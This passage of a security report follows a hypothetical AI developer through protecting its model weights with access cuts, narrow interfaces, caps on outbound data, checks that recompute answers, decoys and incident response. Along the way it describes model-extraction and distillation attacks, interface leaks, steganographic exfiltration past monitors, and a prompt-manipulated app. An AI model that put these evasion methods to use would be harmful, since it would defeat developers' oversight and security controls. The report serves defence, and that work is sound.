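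Untracked copies of the weights are easier to find because they are so large. Northmoor's smallest full copy takes up 500 gigabytes, so its monthly search flags any file or folder above 50 gigabytes that the inventory doesn't list. Setting the threshold well below the size of a full copy means the search also catches a copy split into up to nine equal parts. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no untracked copies exist unless somebody has tested the search, so Northmoor's testers hide a dummy copy somewhere on the network and check whether the next search finds it.

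Centralising slows researchers down and leaves them with less material. If Northmoor merges its five research copies into one, projects that used to run side by side will have to share the same machines. If it deletes saved states after 14 days instead of 90, anyone studying how the model changed during training will have fewer of them to work with. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, is less affected because some methods store only the changes, in a small separate file.

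### Cutting the number of people with access

Anyone who can read the weights might steal them, and an outsider might steal that person's login. RAND notes that measures against insiders also hinder attackers who pose as insiders. Its SL3 benchmark allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights, 50 to work on them directly in an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them in an environment that restricts output. No outside service can access the weights, and no one has permanent access.

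Suppose each person who can read Northmoor's weights has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of being the route through which a thief gets them. With 54 such people, the chance of at least one such theft route in a year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁴, or about 10 per cent. After 30 researchers move to an interface at the June deadline, 24 people will still be able to read the weights, and the chance will fall to 4.7 per cent. Cutting that number to 12 would lower it to 2.4 per cent.

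The experts RAND interviewed disagreed particularly about whether that last cut is worth making. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer aggressively reduces the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. On Northmoor's figures, going from 54 to 24 people removes more than twice as much risk as going from 24 to 12, and the second cut would cause more difficulty because the remaining engineers have to cover nights and holidays.

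Those figures assume ordinary attackers. If a state targets Northmoor's staff and each person with access has a 2 per cent chance per year of being the source of a theft, the yearly chance of a theft is 38 per cent with 24 people and 22 per cent with 12. The case for cutting access to the low tens is much stronger against that attacker, so part of the disagreement may be about whom the developer is trying to stop. RAND argues that better interfaces would ease the trade-off, since a researcher who can do the same work without reading the files loses little by giving up access.

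An access list can also be wrong. Experts told RAND that certain people in operations or legal departments may hold "break glass" access, emergency permissions that can include every encryption key. These permissions bypass many normal defences, and the people who hold them are sometimes not very technical. Old login methods create a similar risk. Attackers broke into the software company Citrix by trying passwords through an older email protocol. Such routes can stay open after a company has tightened its main login.

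Northmoor therefore counts every account that could decrypt the weights, including any not on its list. The first count is 31, but the list has only 24 names. The other seven accounts belong to administrators of the system that stores the encryption keys, who could have granted themselves access at any time.

### Replacing the files with narrow interfaces

At SL3, even authorised users are not allowed to read the weight files directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests several substitutes for direct access, and the security team can reject some or add others.

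| Interface | What goes in and comes out | What hinders copying | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Text in; tokens, or scores for possible tokens, out | The security team certifies the code as hard to abuse | Customers, indirectly |
| Training interface | Lists of numbers for the model's inputs and its final layer | The same certification | Trusted researchers |
| Researcher's own code | Any code and data in; a small quota of results out | A cap on outbound data | Up to 100 people |
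| Isolated network | Anything, provided it stays in the room | No outside connections or devices | Up to 50 people |

The public service is the simplest part of the attack surface. A customer sends text and gets back tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The service may also return logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token.

The training interface lets researchers fine-tune a model or apply reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding good answers, without opening the weights. It has two functions. The first takes embedding vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, and returns the results from the model's final layer. The researcher's own code compares those results with the desired ones and calculates gradients, numbers that show in which direction each result should move. The second function takes these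 gradients, traces them back through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs. The researcher decides what the model should learn, and the protected system can adjust the weights on its own side.

Some research doesn't fit this pattern. RAND acknowledges that much existing practice, including popular debugging and interpretability software, gives full access to the weights and so satisfies none of its designs. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so an interface that shows only the final layer hides most of their subject. They would have to write programs that produce small results, or work in the isolated room. There they could examine the weights however they like, but they couldn't bring a laptop, install tools from the internet or take data back to their desks. Most of the ten Northmoor researchers who will keep file access after June are in this group.

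An engineer can undo all this by opening a temporary debugging route straight to the weights to fix a failed service quickly, then forgetting to close it. RAND says that sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that bypasses the monitoring or the limits. Similar oversights are common in ordinary computing. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left control panels for Kubernetes, a program that manages groups of servers, open to the internet without a password. Northmoor checks for forgotten routes by listing every program that has opened a weight file in the past month. It has approved three programs, so any other program on the list needs an explanation.

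### Why an interface can leak weights that it never copies

RAND warns that certifying an interface takes a far stronger test than checking that none of its code copies the weight file. In RAND's simplest counterexample, a function returns a single weight, given its position in the file. Each answer is harmless on its own, but a user can obtain every weight by calling the function repeatedly.

Northmoor's model has a trillion weights, so a user who reads one weight per call, at a thousand calls a second, would need about 32 years to read them all. If an engineer lets the function return a thousand weights per call, which would look like a minor improvement in a code review, the same user would finish in under 12 days.

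Other leaks are harder to spot. Training relies on a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong a model's output is. RAND says an engineer who can choose any formula can easily extract the weights from the scores alone, because the scores depend on the weights. Its training interface therefore exchanges only specified kinds of numbers and doesn't run the researcher's formula next to the weights.

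Functions that are safe on their own can also leak when combined. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls this a composition attack and says that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. The draft describes two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip's built-in software verifies the sequence of tasks as well as each task. Alternatively, a developer can permit only fixed bundles of operations that it has checked individually and together. This requires no help from chip makers but may complicate the developer's own software.

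A reviewer of an interface must therefore work out what a user could learn from a million calls, including calls to other permitted functions. This is practical only when the interface offers few functions. RAND asks for code that gives simple forms of access and uses as little outside software as possible.

### Stripping the machines that hold the weights

At SL3, RAND says machines that store weights or their encryption keys should not be used for less secure work or shared with other organisations, although cloud companies commonly put several customers on one machine. At SL4, the developer should also remove cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi parts and antennas, and either remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy. All traffic in and out should go through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. Staff devices with sensitive access should run a much more limited operating system,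 such as a Chromebook's.

Attackers can get in through programs or suppliers that have no connection to the work being protected. The breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date. The attackers who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and ventilation contractor, which had access to Target's network.

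AI software is particularly hard to strip down. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other programs. In December 2022, an attacker replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, with a malicious package that extracted data from the machines it infected. A developer that wants SL4 must either work hard to secure such a toolkit or write its own. Nevo's essay for IFP proposes that DARPA, the US defence research agency, develop tools to rewrite existing software and replace insecure components with verified ones. The essay notes that leading AI companies' codebases can run to billions of lines, so few developers could do this by hand.

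Stripping a machine makes it harder for researchers to install new libraries. At Northmoor, installing one on the research cluster takes a few minutes. On a stripped machine, the library would need a security review first and might be rejected. But unusual activity also stands out more on a stripped machine. RAND counts this as a separate benefit of a small attack surface, because staff can investigate every unexpected event when there are few of them.

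Machines also tend to regain software over time, as engineers install things to solve immediate problems. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the developer keeps a read-only reference copy of all software that affects the weights' security and frequently compares the running machines with it. A difference may be a sign of a break-in or a diagnostic tool that an engineer left behind, but the team has to correct it either way.

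### Isolating what is left

Once only a few people, programs and connections need the weights, the developer can put the weights inside a boundary. In RAND's SL4 benchmark, the boundary may enclose one machine or an entire data centre, as long as the developer has defined every connection that crosses it. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can offer such a boundary. At SL5, the developer keeps all weights that are not in production use on a network with no connection to the outside world.

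The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns this into a design with two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer boundary surrounds a network used to develop, train and internally use models. This network may include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links, but has no connection to external networks. Inside this network, the inner boundary surrounds weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive weights and the few systems that must read them directly. Training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and inference (running the model to get answers) all take place inside an enclave.

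Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in the enclaves, and the draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a line, sees the result and types the next. Researchers who now try 30 small variations in an afternoon would have to get each program tested and signed, so most would probably plan larger batches and explore less. To limit this loss, the draft allows quick experiments in the outer network, on confined machines without direct access to the sensitive weights. It predicts that AI models will write and run many of these experiments. Less sensitive models can also stay outside the enclaves.

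Training a model across several sites becomes much harder, because each weight enclave must be in a single building and enclaves in different places are not allowed to connect directly over a network. Anything too large for an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by courier. Northmoor's full set of weights would fit on a drive or two, but couriers are too slow for ordinary distributed training, in which the sites combine their updates at every step. If a step takes 20 seconds, the sites need to combine updates 4,320 times a day, and a daily courier would let them do it once.

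As one speculative way around this, the draft suggests that the sites run reinforcement learning separately and exchange updates by courier each day, but it says that training across several sites may prove infeasible under the rule. A developer would then have to put all the chips for a training run in one place, with enough electricity to run them, or wait for training methods that need less communication. That choice affects where a company builds, so the company has to decide years before the enclave opens.

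Isolated networks also leak. One expert told RAND that networks holding secret and top-secret material communicated with the outside by accident about 300 times a year. The security company ESET counted 17 sets of malware, built over 15 years, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. An attacker may also break an important service, hoping that staff will hurriedly connect a debugging device to fix it. RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids the connection, even if the outage lasts longer as a result. The SL4 benchmark has the developer look for leaks before an attacker finds them, by running software that repeatedly tries to contact an internet address from inside the isolated network. Any successful connection means the isolation has failed.

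### Whether to do this first

One reason to remove routes to the weights before strengthening them is that removal can reduce the risk of theft more. Suppose a developer has 40 independent routes to its weights, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of letting a thief through. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If the developer removes 30 routes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If it instead keeps all 40 and halves the chance on each, the overall chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent.

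This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of removal, because it cuts the number of routes by three-quarters but the risk of each route by only half. Cutting the risk of each route by three-quarters would also bring the total to about 18 per cent. But the developer would have to do this successfully for all 40 routes, and check its work again whenever the software changed.

It would also have to deal with flaws it doesn't know about. RAND cites its own 2017 study of zero-days, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and its discovery by anyone else. Nobody can patch the flaw during that time, but an AI developer that has removed the program is safe from all of its flaws. RAND also quotes Mark Dowd, a security researcher, who says that if the attacker is persistent, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and the particular bug hardly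 matters.

Reducing the attack surface also lets a security team examine each remaining route more closely. If Northmoor's team has 2,000 hours a year for reviewing and testing routes, it can spend 50 hours on each of 40 routes or 200 hours on each of ten. At SL4, RAND recommends that a developer keep reducing the surface until people can comprehensively review, monitor and test everything that remains, often by hand.

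The argument weakens when routes differ in risk. Suppose 39 of the 40 routes have a 1 per cent chance each, and the last, an email system without proper login checks, has a 30 per cent chance. The total chance of theft is 53 per cent. If the developer removes 30 of the safer routes, the total is still 36 per cent. If it removes nothing but cuts the email system's risk to 1 per cent, the total is 33 per cent, and the repair might take a week. The argument also weakens when routes share a flaw. If all 40 depend on one login system, and a flaw in that system is the only way through, removing 30 of them achieves almost nothing.

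RAND's own order reflects this. Its first two levels consist mainly of basic practices such as prompt software updates, email security, good passwords and physical login keys, and RAND tells developers to worry most about blind spots. Aggressively reducing the attack surface becomes the key theme only at SL3. RAND generally recommends getting one level's measures working well before moving on to the next. Centralising the copies is an exception, because it appears at SL2 as a precondition for many other controls.

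The experts gave no clear support for putting surface reduction first, either. They agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones contribute most to security. They agreed overwhelmingly that sound basic infrastructure is important and that confidential computing is promising. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during use so that the host machine's operator can't read it.

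Of the other proposals, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes closest to putting removing attack surface first, since its earliest requirements include the isolated network and enclaves with minimal software. But the draft includes only measures with long lead times, so these requirements come early for scheduling reasons. Nevo's essay for IFP recommends hardened interfaces to the weights, for insiders as well as outsiders, and isolated access where researchers need the most freedom. These measures fall under one of the essay's five areas of work, which it doesn't rank.

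Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked their proposals in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed senior experts, held a workshop with 14 participants and asked seven more people how difficult each proposal would be. Reducing the attack surface appears on neither of their top-ten lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness. However, confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Both would narrow a machine operator's access to the weights, so the experts did value part of the idea. The lists are weak evidence about what a single developer should do, because they also cover projects for governments and the whole industry, and deleting one company's unused copies was never likely to rank among those.

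Anthropic's experience suggests that the steps overlap in practice. Although it didn't present surface reduction as the starting point for its ASL-3 protections, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems when it began to limit outbound data. It says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Controlling the remaining routes can therefore reveal others that an earlier search missed.

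Northmoor should first fix its logins and updates and, at the same time, search for copies of the weights. It can then start reducing the attack surface. Larger purchases, such as specialised hardware and additional monitoring systems, should mostly come after that, because otherwise Northmoor will pay to protect machines and connections it is about to remove.

### The public service

Northmoor can't remove its public service without giving up its income. The isolated network in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains nothing that the public can reach, and the draft justifies this by assuming a company whose models are valuable mainly for internal research. Northmoor depends on subscriptions, so it has to accept messages from strangers and send them answers.

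Strangers can use those messages for an ordinary break-in. The application MathGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' maths questions into computer code, then ran the code. An attacker was able to phrase requests so that the program exposed its internal settings. Northmoor reduces this risk by keeping the machines that handle customers' messages separate from those that hold the weights. A simple connection between them carries only inputs and outputs.

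A model's answers also contain information about its weights. Using them to work out the weights is called model extraction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that attackers could closely replicate models offered through paid prediction services. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), which RAND cites, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary customer access to recover one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

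The method exploited a language model's last layer, which expands a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The layer's weights determine a pattern in those scores, so an attacker who collects enough of them can work out the weights, up to a mathematical transformation. Public services at the time let customers adjust and read token scores in ways that exposed the pattern. OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response, which made the attack harder or more expensive. Most customers only wanted text, so the changes would hardly have affected them.

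If Northmoor's model turns 16,000 internal numbers into scores for 200,000 tokens, its last layer has 3.2 billion weights, only about 0.3 per cent of the total. The scores expose the deeper layers less directly. But the experts RAND consulted rated full extraction anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible, and RAND says it is unclear whether a thief could use a fraction of the weights. A developer can reasonably treat the 2024 attack as a sign that its interface returned more than customers needed.

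RAND's benchmarks restrict the service further at each level. SL3 limits how many requests one set of login details can make, SL4 adds small random changes to token scores, and SL5 makes every answer take the same time so that attackers can't learn anything from delays. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of the others in its report. They also make the service less useful to honest customers. Random changes to token scores, for example, hinder customers who use them to judge how confident a model is.

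These measures do little against distillation, because an imitator learns from the same answers that paying customers receive. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained a competing model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both companies were accusing competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind the accusations.

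If Anthropic's figures are right, limits on each account are not enough. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore has the developer look for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account, and block suspected distillation. RAND also notes that an attacker who steals an employee's login could use it to reset the request limits on a customer account.

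Imitating a model through distillation still takes chips, engineers and usually a decent model to start from, and the imitation learns mainly from the subjects the attacker asked about. A distilled model is therefore less valuable than the original weights, but it is much easier to get because the attacker doesn't have to enter the building or the network.

The developer can still reduce what each answer reveals. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and these are especially useful for training an imitation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing these steps before a response leaves an enclave to save outbound capacity, which would also give an imitator less to learn from. Northmoor now sends customers only the final answer and a short summary of the reasoning. It has also switched off token scores for everyone except 12 customers who showed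 they need them, and it checks those accounts every week.

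## Capping outbound data and detecting theft in time

After Northmoor has removed the connections it doesn't need, the machines that hold its weights must still send answers to customers, results to researchers and status reports to administrators. An intruder on one of those machines can try to send the weights out over the same connections.

The size of the weights makes them hard to steal unnoticed. A stolen list of passwords might take up one megabyte and leave in under a second, but Northmoor's full weights take up two million megabytes. A thief must transfer them either quickly, which is easy to notice, or slowly, which gives the security team time to find the transfer. An outbound data cap rules out the fast transfer.

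### How long a theft takes

Three numbers determine how long a thief needs:

time to theft = size of the weights ÷ factor by which the thief can shrink them ÷ rate that escapes notice

The control works if the developer can detect the theft and stop it in less time than that.

An intruder who sends out Northmoor's 2 TB of weights at 0.1 MB per second, slowly enough to pass for ordinary traffic, needs 20 million seconds, or 231 days. Shrinking the weights tenfold first cuts this to 23 days. If the intruder can also send 1 MB per second unnoticed, the theft takes 2.3 days. Northmoor needs seven days on average to detect an intruder, so it would probably stop the first two thefts but not the third.

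The outbound data rate has to include every route the thief can use. Ten connections that each leak 0.1 MB per second together leak 1 MB per second, so capping each connection is not enough without also capping the total.

Even a theft that takes longer than the average detection time can go unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that the defender has the same chance of noticing the theft every day. If Northmoor's chance is one in seven each day, detection takes seven days on average, but a thief who needs 23 days still escapes about 3 per cent of the time, and one who needs 2.3 days about 70 per cent. In practice the daily chance probably varies, because an intruder who goes unnoticed for the first week may have found a place where nobody looks.

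### How far a thief can shrink the weights

In 2024, RAND advised developers to set caps as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still. RAND reasoned that a model still works decently when its weights are compressed to a quarter of their size, as Northmoor does for customers' requests. It added that many models are divided into parts called experts, only some of which process any one token, so a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from a quarter of the weights. Together, these two reductions would shrink the file sixteenfold.

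Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief who doesn't need to run the model straight away could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to steal it under a cap on outbound data from months to days. They measured the sixteenfold reduction on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a common test of knowledge. The figures for larger models are extrapolations, although the experiments suggest that larger models may be easier to shrink.

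The table applies these factors to Northmoor. The last column gives the highest total rate at which a theft would still take eight days, which allows seven days to detect it and one to stop it.

| Reduction | File to steal | Time at 0.1 MB/s | Time at 1 MB/s | Highest rate for an eight-day theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 231 days | 23 days | 2.9 MB/s |
| 4 times | 500 GB | 58 days | 5.8 days | 0.72 MB/s |
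| 10 times | 200 GB | 23 days | 2.3 days | 0.29 MB/s |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 14 days | 1.4 days | 0.18 MB/s |
| 100 times | 20 GB | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours | 0.029 MB/s |

The reductions are all measured from the full 2 TB, so a thief who starts with one of Northmoor's compressed copies cannot shrink it as much further.

A developer should set its cap for the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief. Northmoor uses the hundredfold compression figure, even though nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model, because its equipment will stay in place for years and compression methods will improve. The resulting cap is 0.029 MB per second, about four times the speed of a dial-up modem. Northmoor also replaces the 2 TB dummy file in its tests with a 20 GB one, because a control that stops the large file might let the small one through.

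### Caps in use and proposed

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which cap outbound data. It called them more experimental than its other new controls, many of which follow the practice of other security-conscious companies. Its systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft.

Anthropic expected that its limits on outbound data would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems. It also treated the limits as preparation for isolated networks, in case those become necessary. It did not publish the limits, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take.

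In its SL3 benchmark, RAND gives example data limits for researchers who run their own code on the weights. The machine that holds the weights would return at most 400 KB an hour, or less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights in a year. Alternatively, each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 GB, with a firm limit of perhaps 50 accounts.

A hundredfold reduction would shrink Northmoor's 2 TB of weights to 20 GB, the size of the smallest copy in the table. The limit of one per cent a year also allows 20 GB, so a thief could take a usable model in a year without exceeding it. If Northmoor first divides the size of the weights by ten, as RAND advises, the limit falls to 2 GB a year and the same theft takes ten years. The monthly quotas are weaker because an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could send out 20 GB in 12 days, although one stolen account would need 20 months.

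Northmoor therefore gives the 30 researchers who work through its interface a joint limit of 2 GB a year. Each can take out about 180 KB a day, or roughly 30,000 words of plain text. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, which comes to 360 KB over an eight-hour day, so the limit leaves room for written results but not for large datasets or many detailed images. It would delay a thief for years even if nobody noticed the theft, whereas the eight-day cap depends on somebody noticing.

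At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the output limit because it no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines at the most critical points. An intruder who takes over a server can change its settings, including a cap set in software. A separate device on the cable, or a connection too slow to exceed the cap, still limits the server's output.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise calls for a physical limit on outbound data at the boundary of each weight enclave, to prevent theft of the weights even if other security measures fail. Such a limit is practical only if the weights are far larger than the outputs that have to leave. That is plausible for an enclave used for training or internal research, where most results can stay inside.

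### When the traffic is larger than the weights

A popular public service doesn't meet that condition. Suppose Northmoor's customers receive a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each. That is 4 TB a day, twice the size of the full weights and eight times the size of the compressed copies that generate the tokens.

Northmoor could still cap the service at the rate its customers need, which is 4 TB a day, or 46 MB per second. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a limit of this kind in 2024, according to Brown and colleagues. The cap would stop a thief from sending out a large burst of data, but a thief who could hide data in 1 per cent of the permitted traffic would still get 40 GB out every day. At that rate, the 200 GB copy would take five days to steal and the 20 GB copy 12 hours.

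To detect hidden data in a model's answers, the defender can search for long strings of numbers or use another language model to flag improbable text. These filters take few resources to run and catch careless thieves, but a capable thief can hide data in text that reads normally, a technique called steganography. The defender therefore needs to know whether the model produced each answer.

### Running the model again

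*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for hidden data in a model's answers by recomputing them. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same model given the same request and seed should therefore produce the same answer, though small rounding differences between runs sometimes change a token. In the paper's experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens could change in this way. A thief who alters an answer to carry hidden data will usually have to insert tokens that an untampered run would not have produced.

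The check has four steps:

1. The server that faces customers records each request, its answer, the seed and the exact version of the model and software.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records and runs a trusted copy of the model on them.
3. For each token, the verification server estimates how likely an honest run with that seed was to choose it.
4. The security team investigates if too many tokens are unlikely.

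The verification server already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. This typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently, and the server doesn't have to keep up with waiting customers.

The method limits how much data a thief can hide in an answer, because hiding data requires a choice between tokens that would pass the check. A point in the answer where two tokens would pass can hide one bit, and a point where only one would pass can't hide anything. If an answer of 1,000 tokens had 20 points where two would pass and only one would pass everywhere else, it could carry 20 hidden bits, less than three bytes, in roughly 4,000 bytes of text. The measured limit is higher because some tokens look suspicious even in honest runs, and the check has to tolerate them.

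Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 requests and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for hidden data. If a service sends out 1,000 GB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The percentage is an upper limit, and they expect real thieves to achieve less.

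The 200-day figure assumes that the thief doesn't compress the weights first. Tenfold compression cuts the time to 20 days, and hundredfold compression cuts it to two. At Northmoor, 0.5 per cent of 4 TB a day is 20 GB, so a thief would need 100 days to take the full weights, ten days for the 200 GB copy and one day for the 20 GB copy. Recomputation makes Northmoor's public service much safer than a cap alone does, but it doesn't give the company its eight days against hundredfold compression.

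Defenders can catch a thief who exceeds the limit by checking only a random sample of answers. If 1 per cent of answers carry detectable hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. One odd answer is weak evidence of theft, but a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The thief can lower the risk of detection by tampering with fewer answers, but the theft then takes longer.

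False alarms are harder to judge. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, while its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. If the rate applies to each token and Northmoor rechecks a billion tokens a day, the first figure could mean up to ten million false flags daily and the second 100,000. Staff can't review either number one by one, so they have to add up the scores by customer, by machine or over time. No single way of adding them up is best against every thief. Totals for each customer would miss someone who hides a little data in answers to thousands of customers, though totals for each machine might reveal the theft.

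The guarantee also requires that the intruder not control the verification server, falsify the records, predict which answers the server will check or choose the seeds. Each outgoing message must match a recorded request, and the intruder must have no other channel, such as the timing of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues leave open whether carefully chosen requests could create more points where several tokens pass the check. Services that use a small model to draft text for a larger one may need a modified version of the method.

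Northmoor has one practical reason to build the system anyway, which is that the same check helps engineers find bugs. Faulty software also makes answers differ from what the model should have produced.

### Whether caps are worth their cost

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft, with little effect on legitimate work. Others thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping a thief.

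The two groups may have been thinking partly of different systems. Northmoor's cap of 0.029 MB per second lets 2.5 GB a day out of the training cluster, which is plenty for progress charts and error messages. On the public service, the same cap would let through about 7,200 tokens a second, but customers need 11.6 million, so Northmoor would have to turn away all but one request in 1,600.

Sceptics also make a good point that engineers sometimes legitimately need to move the full weights out of the training cluster, for example to a new data centre, which would take more than two years at the capped rate. That requires an exception to the cap, which a thief will try to exploit. Northmoor requires such transfers to go on encrypted drives, with several people approving each one. This keeps the network cap intact but makes the handling of drives more important, since the cap can't stop someone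 from carrying one out of the building.

RAND warns that caps could also become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. A 20 GB model shrunk sixteenfold would be 1.25 GB, which could be sent out in 12 hours under Northmoor's cap.

Supporters of caps have the better case for systems that don't serve the public, where a low cap has few drawbacks and slows a thief however they got in. For a public service, a cap gives little protection unless the operator also checks what the answers contain.

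### Logs, alarms and decoys

A cap on outbound data only slows theft, so the security team has to notice it before the attacker has copied all the weights. To do that, the team needs reliable records, which an intruder has good reason to delete. Starting at SL2, RAND asks developers to log access to the weights in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. At SL4, it asks them to protect the logs with hardware.

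Developers can also make tampering with logs visible. Rinberg and colleagues suggest computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each record and combining the hashes so that changing one record changes the combined hash. Other systems keep copies of the hashes and compare them from time to time. An intruder would then have to break into many separate systems to rewrite the history. This doesn't help if the original record was false, so the machine that writes the log needs as much protection as the log itself.

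Anomaly detection means searching these records for behaviour that differs from the normal pattern. RAND's list of warning signs includes jumps in traffic, unusually long connections, many new connections and large amounts of output that no human could read. RAND also recommends that staff inspect a sample of the traffic by hand.

An alarm that measures traffic over a single day can miss a slow theft that an alarm covering a longer period would catch. Suppose Northmoor's alarm goes off when a machine in the training cluster sends out 1 GB more than usual in a day. A thief who leaks 0.01 MB per second sends only 0.86 GB a day, so he never triggers the alarm and has the 20 GB copy after 23 days. A second alarm, set at 5 GB above normal over 30 days, goes off on the sixth day.

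More sensitive alarms create more work. If Northmoor monitors 5,000 machines and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day, its staff must handle about ten a day, or 3,650 a year. If a real theft happens once in ten years and triggers one alarm, only about one alarm in 36,500 is real. People who have seen thousands of false alarms tend to dismiss the next one.

Northmoor deals with this partly by combining signals. An unusual transfer on its own goes into a queue for the next morning, but one from a machine where an unapproved program has just opened a weight file alerts the analyst on call immediately. Two-party authorisation also helps, because any access to the weights without a matching approval is suspicious in itself.

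Decoys produce far fewer false alarms. A decoy, or honeypot, is a false file, account or machine that nobody needs for real work, so anyone who accesses it has either made a mistake or has bad intentions. RAND includes decoys in its SL3 benchmark, and Anthropic reported using them in 2025. Northmoor has placed five folders that look like saved states from training among its real ones. An intruder who finds them beside five real folders and can't tell them apart has an even chance of opening a decoy first.

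An insider who knows which folders are decoys will avoid them, so only two members of the security team have the list. The monthly search for unknown copies flagged all five decoys, so those two now remove them from the results before anyone else sees them.

### Cutting the connection

Even when an alarm looks serious, the organisation may be slow to respond. From SL2 upward, RAND requires qualified people to be available around the clock. At SL4, the security team must have the power to resist pressure from other parts of the company, and preventing leaks takes priority over the company's other goals. A developer still has to specify which people and connections these requirements apply to.

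Northmoor first compared the cost of interrupting its public service with the cost of a theft. The service earns $1.2 million a day, so a four-hour interruption costs $200,000. If losing the weights would cost the $300 million spent on training, an interruption that would prevent the theft is worth its cost when the alarm has more than about a one in 1,500 chance of being real (0.2 ÷ 300). An ordinary traffic alarm has only a one in 36,500 chance of being real, so it doesn't justify the interruption, but an alarm from a decoy almost certainly does.

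The analyst on call can therefore disconnect the training or research cluster at any hour without asking anybody. The analyst can disconnect the whole public service only if a decoy raises an alarm or a second analyst agrees, and the chief executive hears about it afterwards. Reconnecting always takes two people, one of them from the security team, because engineers under pressure to restore a service may reconnect it before anyone has found the intruder.

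Some thefts would finish before any of these people could respond. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and sends out one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 2 TB model, each server would send only 200 MB, which takes less than four minutes at 1 MB per second. Only automatic limits, including a cap on the total sent by all the servers, can take effect in time.

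Northmoor can usually take milder steps than shutting down the public service. Rinberg and colleagues suggest first lowering output limits for the customers or machines involved, then isolating machines that repeatedly produce suspicious answers and examining their software. Staff can contact the customers, who may simply have an unusual use for the model. Several related detections on different systems call for a full investigation. A developer could also hold back an answer that fails the check and generate it again, though customers would then have to wait for the check. To protect privacy, the system can count suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and let staff look more closely only when a count gets too high.

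Northmoor can't disconnect its reseller's machines itself, so their contract now requires the reseller to disconnect the model within an hour of a call. Northmoor also keeps the phone number of the reseller's security desk.

The next step is to revoke logins and encryption keys. Cancelling the logins stops the thief from using a stolen account again. Changing the keys protects weights that are still encrypted, as long as the thief doesn't already have the old keys. It doesn't protect a copy the thief has already decrypted, or stop a leak from a machine running the model, because that machine already holds the weights in readable form. Northmoor therefore disconnects the machine first, then saves the evidence, and only then changes the keys.

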